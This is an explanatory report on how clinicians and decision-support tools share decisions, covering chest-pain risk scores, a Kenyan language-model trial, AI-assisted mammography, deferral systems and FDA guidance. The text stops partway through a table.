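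Chest pain is a good test case for tools that recommend less care. *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) reports that only about 20% of emergency patients with chest pain have a heart problem that needs prompt treatment. Yet most Western hospitals admit two-thirds of patients with chest pain for further tests. The HEART score gives up to two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, the blood test for heart damage. For a score of 3 or less, it recommends sending the patient home without more tests. Its designers chose the points from clinical experience rather than fitting them to data.

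Poldervaart and colleagues tested the score on 3,648 patients at nine Dutch hospitals. All began with usual care, then started using the score one at a time, in random order, at six-week intervals. Doctors could overrule its recommendation.

Using the score appeared safe. Within six weeks, 18.9% of patients assessed with the score had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or a procedure to open an artery, compared with 22.2% under usual care. After adjustment for hospital and date, the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower with the score. The researchers had set a limit of 3 points in advance for an acceptable increase, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 2.1 points.

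But the HEART score hardly changed what doctors did. The share of patients who went home within four hours rose by an estimated 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 7.0). About 39% of patients had a low score, and doctors still admitted or ordered further tests for 41% of them, according to MDedge's *HEART score can safely identify low risk chest pain*.

Some of this caution may have been justified, because doctors may have recognised patients who were sicker than expected from their scores. Of the 67 low-score patients they admitted, 7 (10%) turned out to have too little blood reaching the heart, while 2% of all low-score patients had a major cardiac event. The comparison is imperfect because these are different outcomes and admitted patients have more tests, which find more disease. Doctors also admitted about nine patients without the blood-flow problem for each one who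 had it, so whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how harmful a needless admission is compared with a missed case.

The trial also shows that a fixed rule can fail when its inputs are wrong. One low-score patient died four weeks later of an unknown cause. The doctor had calculated a score of 3, but the correct score was 4, which would have led to a recommendation to admit.

In a trial of 282 patients at one US hospital, researchers tested the HEART Pathway, which adds a second troponin test three hours after the patient arrives. Sanders and colleagues report that 57% of patients in the HEART Pathway group had a stress test or a scan of the heart's arteries within 30 days, compared with 69% in the usual-care group. The second blood test may have made doctors more willing to send patients home. Hospitals that test more patients to begin with also have more needless tests to avoid.

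Even here, doctors ordered tests for 19 of the 66 patients whom the pathway classed as low-risk. None of the 19 had a major cardiac event in the next 30 days, but 19 patients are too few to show that the tests were unnecessary. If the true risk were one in ten, a group of 19 would still have no events about one time in seven.

Doctors followed the advice more often in a later programme that used the HEART score for 12,128 patients. They tested, observed or admitted only 12% of those with low scores, according to Relias Media's *Which Chest Pain Patients Require Further Testing, Intervention, or Discharge?*. The score itself cannot explain the gap between 12% and 41%, which may reflect local habits, training, fear of being sued or differences in what each study counted as an override.

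### Better allocation without fewer heart attacks

A larger study from California examined whether advice could shift tests from patients who did not need them to patients who did. In *Graded Coronary Risk Stratification for Emergency Department Patients With Chest Pain*, Mark, Huang and colleagues (2021) analysed 154,914 visits to 21 emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente. In 2018, 13 of the departments gained access to a tool called RISTRA-ACS, and the other eight did not. The tool combines the HEART Pathway with another score to estimate a patient's risk of a major cardiac event within 60 days. If the risk was 2% or less, doctors could choose to order no further tests.

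The table shows the share of patients who had a stress test or an examination of the heart's arteries within 30 days. "Before" covers 2016 and 2017, and "after" covers 2019.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 departments with the tool | 42.4% | 35.1% | −7.3 points |
| 8 departments without it | 36.3% | 30.7% | −5.6 points |

In a study of only the first group, the tool would have appeared to cause the full 7.3-point decline, although most of it was happening anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this trend and for differences between patients, the decline linked to the tool was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

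That small average combines two larger changes. Testing fell by 2.5 points among patients with a risk of 2% or less (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7) and rose by 2.8 points among the rest (0.6 to 4.9). Both changes would be improvements if doctors had been making the mistakes that Mullainathan and Obermeyer described, testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. But the rate of major cardiac events did not change measurably overall or in either group. Sixty days may be too short to see a benefit. Mark and colleagues cite a trial of heart scans in which differences in cardiac events became clear only after nearly two years.

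Doctors opened the tool in just 14% of eligible visits, so it is surprising that it changed testing at all. All the doctors in those departments had been trained on chest pain and the scores, and some may have applied the training from memory. The departments with the tool may also have already been more willing to change. Kaiser Permanente chose departments where doctors were interested in leading the work, rather than choosing at random.

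Many other studies of such tools have no comparison group. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* reviewed 22 attempts to get clinicians to use rules for X-rays and scans, and 16 followed only a single group. *The High‐Sensitivity HEART Pathway Safely Reduces Hospitalizations Regardless of Sex or Race* compared patients who arrived between January 2019 and April 2020 with those who arrived between November 2020 and February 2022. The COVID-19 pandemic began near the end of the first period and changed both who came to hospital and how readily doctors admitted them, so a fall in admissions between the two periods is weak evidence about the tool.

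### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to check a clinician's notes for possible mistakes. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that clinicians had to ask for the tool's help in early versions, and few did because it interrupted their work. Penda then made the tool run automatically while clinicians write. It now warns them if it detects a problem, but they can ignore the warning.

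Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients they saw between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and in 2.0% of the others.

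After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the result reversed. The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably mattered so much because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another the numbers were 24 and 329. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

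The written records did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, treating high blood pressure or identifying malnourished children. The tool comments on notes as clinicians write them, so it can improve the notes without changing much else. Fuller notes can also make the same care look better to a reviewer who never saw the patient.

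Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings in the trial and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

These figures suggest automation neglect, since clinicians often departed from advice that the experts thought good. However, the clinicians had spoken to the patients and may have known things that were not in the notes. Patients at these clinics also might not have been able to afford a recommended test. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that variable use of the advice may have reduced the tool's benefit. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a newer one would help patients only if clinicians acted on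 its better advice.

### When AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software could not clear a woman on its own.

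*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the trial's main results. The outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with double reading.

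The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the difference as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11, so the trial is much stronger evidence that AI did not increase missed cancers than that it reduced them.

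The AI-supported method also detected a larger share of cancers than double reading, which detected 73.8%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected at screening by 29%.

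Interval cancers are a useful measure of automation bias. If radiologists had overlooked many tumours because the software had not marked them, some of those tumours would have been diagnosed within two years and raised the interval cancer rate in the AI group. The trial is more reassuring than the small eye-tracking study described earlier because it measured the net effect of the software in an ordinary screening programme.

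The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Some would have become dangerous, so finding them early helps. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman with such a tumour gains nothing from surgery. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell the two kinds apart.

### Rules that doctors had to follow

Sanders and colleagues' review includes seven binding trials, in which the rule's recommendation determined the next step for every patient. The table gives the results of six of these trials.

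| Patients | What the rule decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children with mild pneumonia (two trials) | Whether to give antibiotics | Fewer prescriptions, no increase in bad outcomes |
| People with a suspected clot in the lung | Whether to do a lung scan | 34% avoided the scan, no clear difference in later clots |
| People with upper abdominal complaints | Which test or treatment to start with | Symptoms 2.5 points better on a 10-point scale |
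| People with an injured ankle or foot | Whether to X-ray before the usual assessment | No clear change in X-rays or length of stay |
| Children with an injured limb | Whether to X-ray before the usual assessment | More X-rays, less time in the department |

The seventh trial compared a rule with a special X-ray for diagnosing a blocked bowel, and its main outcome was accuracy.

The abdominal trial is the best evidence here that a binding rule can improve patients' health, because the comparison group received whatever care their doctors chose. But the rule was part of a package that included a breath test and set treatments. If the test and treatments helped more patients than the doctors' usual choices, doctors free to override the package might have achieved most of the benefit. The lung-clot result is also less certain than it looks in the table. The rate of later clots was 0.6 percentage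 points lower with the rule, but the confidence interval ran from 4.1 points lower to 2.9 points higher.

Comparing these results with those of the advisory trials doesn't show that binding rules work better, because researchers are likely to make a rule binding where they already expect it to be safe. The pneumonia rule, for example, applied only to children with mild disease, so doctors had already excluded the children for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Requiring doctors to obey a score for every adult with chest pain would be riskier, because the possible causes range from a pulled muscle to a torn artery.

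Tools that act without a clinician tend to perform similarly limited tasks. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease examines one kind of photograph and determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist. A computerised insulin protocol adjusts the dose of that one drug based on blood sugar, and a ventilator protocol adjusts breathing support based on measurements of the patient's breathing. A tool that adjusts a dose, like the voice-based AI for insulin described earlier, soon gets another reading and can correct a mistake, whereas a doctor who mistakenly sends home a patient with chest pain may not be able to correct it.

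### The same rule with more or less authority

Researchers have tested the Ottawa Ankle Rules both as advice and as a binding rule, which seems to allow a direct comparison. In the French trial described earlier, doctors could override the rules, and the share of patients they X-rayed was more than 20 percentage points lower than for doctors without the rules. In a Canadian trial that made the rules binding, the number of X-rays did not change.

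The Canadian rules, however, only required staff to X-ray patients who met the criteria. Other patients went on to the usual assessment and could still get an X-ray. The arrangement was meant to save time. The French hospitals had also been X-raying almost everyone, so they had much more room to cut back. We can therefore learn very little from the two results about whether the rules work better as orders or as advice.

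The advice in the French trial may also have led doctors to miss some fractures. Three patients who had not been X-rayed turned out to have fractures, and all three were in the group whose doctors used the rules. The researchers did not actively follow patients up, so there may have been others.

Researchers can also calculate what would have happened in an advisory trial if doctors had always followed the tool. Sanders and colleagues describe a trial of a laboratory score for feverish children. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 41% of children when they had the score and 42% when they didn't. Strict use of the score would have lowered the rate to 31%, so doctors' overrides cancelled nearly all of the possible reduction.

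The same calculation for the HEART Pathway depends on which overrides one removes, because some saved resources and others used them. Doctors sent 40% of patients home early. If they had also discharged the 19 low-risk patients whom they kept for tests, the figure would have been 53%. But they had also discharged nine patients against the pathway's recommendation. Following the pathway in every case, as a binding rule would require, would have raised early discharges to only 47%.

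These calculations estimate numbers of prescriptions and discharges, but not how the patients would have fared. Nobody knows, for example, whether the children who would have gone without antibiotics would have recovered just as well. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to work without the tool, to use it as advice or to follow it as a fixed rule, with the same threshold and the same kinds of patients. None of the 27 trials in the review compared binding with advisory use in this way.

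### Why better decisions may not lead to better health

Some tools can succeed without improving patients' health. The HEART score, for example, is meant to spare patients needless tests, so the best realistic result is fewer tests with no increase in heart attacks. AI Consult, however, is meant to prevent mistakes that harm patients. If treatment failures do not fall, there is not yet evidence of its main benefit.

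A real benefit can also be too small to detect, because a warning helps only if the clinician has made a mistake, the tool flags it, the clinician accepts the correction, and the correction changes the course of the illness. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, wrong treatment causes half of these failures, and the tool prevents 13% of the wrong treatments. The tool would then prevent 20 × 0.5 × 0.13, or 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients.

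By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more because many patients share a clinician. The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347. Agweyu and colleagues chose not to extend it, partly because detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The trial could not distinguish a benefit of 1.3 per 1,000 from no benefit, though a benefit of that size could still be worthwhile for a tool that costs about four US cents per patient to run.

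Process measures, such as the number of tests ordered, are sometimes a poor guide to patients' health. Sanders and colleagues cite an analysis of many randomised trials of diagnostic tests, in which a test's effect on doctors' decisions did not correlate with its effect on patients. A scan that changes the treatment doesn't help the patient if the new treatment works no better than the old one. A tool can also help patients without improving diagnosis, for instance by getting the right treatment started sooner. A hospital that counts only tests and prescriptions could keep a tool that does nothing for patients or discard one that helps them.

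## How can the decision be divided between tool and clinician?

Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 850 of 1,000 cases, and doctors override it in 100 of the 1,000. If 40 of the overrides correct an error and 60 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the number of right decisions falls to 830. If 60 correct an error and 40 introduce one, it rises to 870. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding improves care only when more than half of the overrides are right.

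This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. The rule is wrong in 15% of cases, so doctors who reversed its answer in 100 random cases would be right in about 15. Doctors who are right in 40 must have noticed something useful about their patients, but their overrides still make the results worse because the other 60 are wrong.

Mistakes are seldom equally harmful, though. Suppose missing a disease does ten times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it. By the threshold formula in the first section, treatment is worth giving if the chance of disease is above 1 / (1 + 10), or 1 in 11. Overriding a tool's advice not to treat can therefore reduce harm overall even if nine out of ten such overrides prove unnecessary, while overriding its advice to treat does so only if more than ten out of eleven are right.

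The table counts a needless treatment as one unit of harm and a missed disease as ten.

| What the 100 overrides do | Right | Wrong | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give treatment the rule advised against | 40 (400 units gained) | 60 (60 lost) | +340 |
| Withhold treatment the rule advised | 40 (40 gained) | 60 (600 lost) | −560 |
| Withhold treatment the rule advised | 60 (60 gained) | 40 (400 lost) | −340 |

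The doctors in the last row raise the number of right decisions to 870 but still do more harm than good. A hospital therefore needs to know which way its doctors' overrides go as well as how many are right.

### Defaults and required reasons

The lightest restriction is a default, such as a preselected order, which applies the tool's recommendation even if the doctor would never have opened the tool. This guards against inattention, and a doctor who disagrees can override the default with one click. But when she is busy, a wrong recommendation can go through as easily as a right one.

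The evidence for defaults is indirect. Clinicians in Kenya and California seldom opened a tool that gave its answer only on request, so showing the answer automatically may help. But Dutch doctors often did not follow low HEART scores they had calculated themselves. None of these studies compared a preselected order with a blank form.

A hospital can require a doctor to give a written reason or get a colleague's agreement before overriding the tool's recommendation. This guards against casual overrides, but it takes time and may also prevent good overrides based on something the doctor has noticed but can't easily explain. Asking a colleague partly avoids this problem, because the colleague can examine the patient and may notice the same thing.

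British breast screening provides some evidence on second opinions. The second reader of each mammogram can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle the case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 25,856 women. The first reader alone detected 62.7% of cancers and cleared 92.8% of women without cancer. The full process detected 67.6% and cleared 96.1%. These detection rates look low because they are based on every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at screening.

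The extra opinions improved both measures, but they took 2.1 readings per woman instead of one. A hospital that asked for a second opinion only on overrides would need far fewer extra opinions, about 100 per 1,000 cases in the opening example. It is uncertain whether the hospital would benefit as much, because the screening readers were checking each other rather than overruling a tool.

### Overrides in one direction only

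If one mistake is much worse than the other, a hospital can let doctors add tests or treatments that the tool does not recommend but forbid them to omit any that it recommends. With the ten-to-one harms above, this rule would allow the overrides in the first row of the table and prevent those in the other two. The drawback is more testing and treatment, since every permitted override adds some.

In the Canadian trial of the Ottawa Ankle Rules, doctors could order X-rays that the rules did not call for, and the number of X-rays did not clearly change. If a hospital adopts a rule to cut needless tests, letting doctors add tests freely may defeat the purpose.

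The direction in which doctors may override the tool also has to suit the treatment. A doctor who may not withhold a recommended drug would have to give a blood thinner to a patient who had a brain haemorrhage last week. The hospital could list such exceptions, but no list would include all of them. One-directional overrides are therefore safer for steps that do little harm when unnecessary, such as a second look at a scan.

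A service can also restrict what the tool can do while leaving doctors free to decide. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a breast-screening service that added AI as an extra reader to flag cases after standard double reading. Used this way, AI can cause false alarms and extra work, but it cannot cancel a radiologist's decision to call a woman back.

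### Letting the tool's confidence decide

Under delegation, each case goes to either the tool or the clinician, and neither overrides the other. One way to assign cases is by the tool's confidence. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, built CoDoC, a system that does this for medical images.

CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each. It does not use the images, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say a few hundred cases are usually enough to train it.

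For each score, CoDoC compares how the AI and the clinicians performed on past films. Suppose that, of 50 films with scores near 0.4, the AI read 35 correctly and clinicians read 42 correctly. CoDoC would send new films with similar scores to a clinician. If, of 500 films with scores near 0.05, the AI read 498 correctly and clinicians read 480 correctly, CoDoC would use the AI's answer for new films in that range. The service can also set CoDoC to give more weight to missed cancers than to false alarms. Because there may be very few cancers at any one score, CoDoC smooths the results across neighbouring scores, which makes its cut-offs less dependent on chance.

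The table shows results on the British mammograms.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with a third reader if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The result in the last row is impressive, with two-thirds less reading and no loss of accuracy. The headline claim of 25% fewer false positives is a little high, since these figures imply a fall of about a fifth. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version with one reader as more accurate than double reading, but it detected cancer in about 13 fewer of the 414 women who had it. In an American dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% without lowering sensitivity, but the test set had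 only about 30 cancers.

Handing cases over to a clinician does not always help. The researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them but did not improve the two most accurate. The researchers also trained CoDoC on the same cases they tested it on, to see whether any rule based on confidence could have helped those two. This should have made its results look better than they were, but there was still almost no improvement. A hospital could run this check on its own records before paying clinicians to review the cases a tool is unsure about.

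CoDoC's results come from historical data, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research purely theoretical. No patient's care depended on it.

**Adding a third choice.** Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let software choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They used the public data from the experiment with 227 radiologists, where a similar calculation had favoured leaving most cases to either the doctor or the AI alone. The three-way choice was right for 97.5% of findings, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always saw the AI's prediction. Choosing only between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right for 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

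The best version did just as well when it was given only the name of the disease, without the film or the AI's score. In effect, it was a fixed list of who should decide about each disease. Such a list would be easy for a hospital to use, but a gain this large from so little information needs confirming. The researchers had only 324 films and pooled the radiologists' answers into one imaginary reader. They found the same result on two larger datasets, but there they had to simulate how the AI would influence radiologists.

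**Language models.** Delegating cases according to a tool's confidence fails if the tool is confident when it is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that read brain scans and describe them in words. The models' average stated confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%, so a hospital that reviewed only low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) measures confidence by asking a model, as a separate question, whether the proposed diagnosis fits the patient's chart. The researchers also tested how confidence changed when they removed the patient's history or replaced the test results that confirmed the disease with normal ones. This check is useful for any tool, because confidence that stays high after the evidence is removed is no basis for delegating a case.

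### What clinicians do when a tool defers

Calculations like CoDoC's assume that clinicians who receive a case from the AI handle it as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine American states. As in the team's earlier trial, the clinicians decided how to treat patients with sudden breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of the condition's three common causes.

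Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, a random half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the researchers hid the predictions they knew to be wrong and a few that were right. In place of each hidden prediction, these clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you", but any predictions about the patient's other possible diseases stayed on the screen. The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

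| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in needless treatment, but clinicians missed as many patients who needed treatment as when they saw wrong advice. Before they began, they had to confirm that the message gave no information about whether the disease was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the disease was absent, or that the predictions on the screen drew their attention to the other diseases. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

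Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the researchers did not design the study to compare them.

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI, concludes from this experiment that deferral moves errors around without removing them. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because accuracy was somewhat higher when the wrong predictions were hidden than when they were shown. The experiment also tested only one way of deferring. A hospital could instead add deferred films to a radiologist's ordinary worklist without any message. She would soon realise that she was receiving only difficult films, unless the hospital mixed in some that were easy for the AI.

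Another option is to give the clinician more information. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes a system by Strong and colleagues in which a language model that leaves a case to the clinician also lists the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. The clinician would then be less likely to misinterpret the lack of an AI diagnosis, but would no longer be judging the case independently of the AI.

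### Separate roles

The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol would rather give doctor and machine different jobs. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argued that radiologists do not know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out their three arrangements:

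- **AI first:** the AI gathers background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist begins the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

The first two arrangements guard against both automation bias and automation neglect because the radiologist doesn't have to weigh the AI's diagnosis against her own. Errors can still pass from one stage to the next. If the AI's summary omits an earlier operation, the radiologist may misread the scan without knowing anything is missing. Case allocation is a form of delegation and requires the same evidence about whether the AI or the radiologist does better on which cases.

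Rajpurkar and Topol expect departments to switch between arrangements. A trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight, then have doctors review them first when it is teaching trainees. Reviewing the X-rays first could help trainees keep practising their own judgement, though no one has tested whether it does.

The editorial is a proposal and calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject, since he co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. The MASAI breast-screening trial supports letting software decide how many radiologists read a scan, but it did not test fully separate roles, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

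### Who should give the first opinion?

If doctor and AI do answer the same question, a service has to decide which goes first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 American doctors. It used the same written cases and scoring as Goh's first trial, in which GPT-4 had made little difference to doctors' scores.

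The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a colleague. In one group, doctors pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. In the other, they wrote their answers first, pasted them in with the case, read the AI's response, and revised their answers or kept them. The AI could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

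| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI, whether they saw its analysis first or second. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). When the AI came second, scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

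The 75% comes from doctors' first answers, before they got a second opinion, so some of their later improvement may come from thinking about the case again. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for their doctors doing better than those in Goh's trial. But part of the difference could be because Everett's doctors pasted in the whole case, which Goh's often did not, or because far fewer of them were new to AI (8% compared with 32%).

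**The AI's second opinion was less independent than it seemed.** The AI was told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers checked 58 of its analyses, half written after it had seen those answers and half written without them. The AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the analyses where it had seen her answers. Without them, it listed all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked on the same case only 3% of the time. The check covered just two of the six cases, and the researchers thought of it only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very large.

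If an AI's list of diagnoses includes one it has partly copied from the doctor, she may take the match as confirmation. She would then be counting the same evidence twice, like the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. To prevent this, the software can send the AI the case without the doctor's diagnosis, store the result, and compare the two afterwards.

The order that gave the AI more influence was bound to score better in this trial, because the AI alone outscored the average unaided doctor and the trial included no planted errors. Asking the doctor first is safer when the tool is less accurate or its mistakes are hard to check. It also leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the advice.

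### Learning from overrides

A service can use such records to find out which doctors' overrides help. For each case, it would store the tool's output and version, the doctor's first judgement, final decision and reason for any override, and what later happened to the patient. The table uses invented figures for a year in which doctors ordered tests for 360 patients whom a tool would have cleared.

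| Reason for testing | Patients | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|
| A finding the tool does not use | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| A symptom already in the score | 300 | 15 (5%) |

With the same ten-to-one ratio of harms, testing is worthwhile above a risk of about 9%. The first kind of override easily clears that threshold, but the second does not. The hospital could ask the tool's developers to add the missing finding, and could show doctors that they are counting the symptom twice.

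Grouping overrides by reason is usually more informative than judging individual doctors. If a doctor is right in 40 of 100 overrides, her true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%. If she is right in 8 of 20, the range is roughly 20% to 60%, which is too wide to show whether she should stop overriding the tool. Doctors who expect a reprimand may also avoid overriding the tool when they should, or write whatever reason is most likely to satisfy the auditor.

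Selective labels limit any such audit, because every patient in the table had the test. The hospital can check whether patients whom doctors chose not to test later became ill, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, but this misses diseases that cause no obvious trouble for years. It could also offer the test to a random sample of these patients. If the test is too risky for that, or the question is whether a treatment works, the hospital needs a trial. In the trial, when the doctor's and the tool's recommendations differ and neither is clearly worse, the hospital could, with the patient's consent, choose at random which to follow and compare the results.

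Delegation creates a similar gap in the records. Once the AI reads easy films alone, the hospital has no radiologists' readings to compare with the AI's, so it cannot tell whether the original division of cases still makes sense after a scanner change or software update. To keep checking, it has to send a random sample of those films to radiologists as well, which uses some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

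## What do law and medical ethics require of the clinician?

Device law in the United States and Europe mostly regulates the companies that make the tools. It favours tools whose output clinicians can check and reject, but it does not specify when a doctor should follow a score. A doctor's legal risk depends mainly on whether a court would think she acted reasonably. There is a good ethical case for accepting a prediction better than her own, but the patient still has a say in how much each outcome matters.

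### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and its maker has to meet the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued in January 2026. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

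1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

The first criterion excludes all software that analyzes medical images, however clearly its output is explained. The third excludes tools that advise patients directly. Risk scores and language models that process a doctor's notes can qualify, but only if they also meet the fourth.

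The fourth criterion concerns how the maker intends clinicians to use the software, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it may be careless, but she does not make the software a device. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the tool is for, which facts it uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record.

One of the agency's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the maker does not adequately disclose which facts the tool takes from the record, whether the test cases were separate from the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

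A doctor may be able to review a recommendation without being able to check the calculation behind it. She could read a summary of how the heart-attack model described earlier worked and see which facts mattered most, but she could not tell whether it had weighed its thousands of inputs correctly. The FDA accepts a general summary even for machine learning. In Jabbour's first trial, clinicians who saw explanations still followed a biased model, so a tool could meet this criterion even if its users cannot catch its mistakes. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the new version puts more emphasis on showing the most relevant details and avoiding information overload, which may help a little.

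Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules | The FDA would regulate |
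|---|---|
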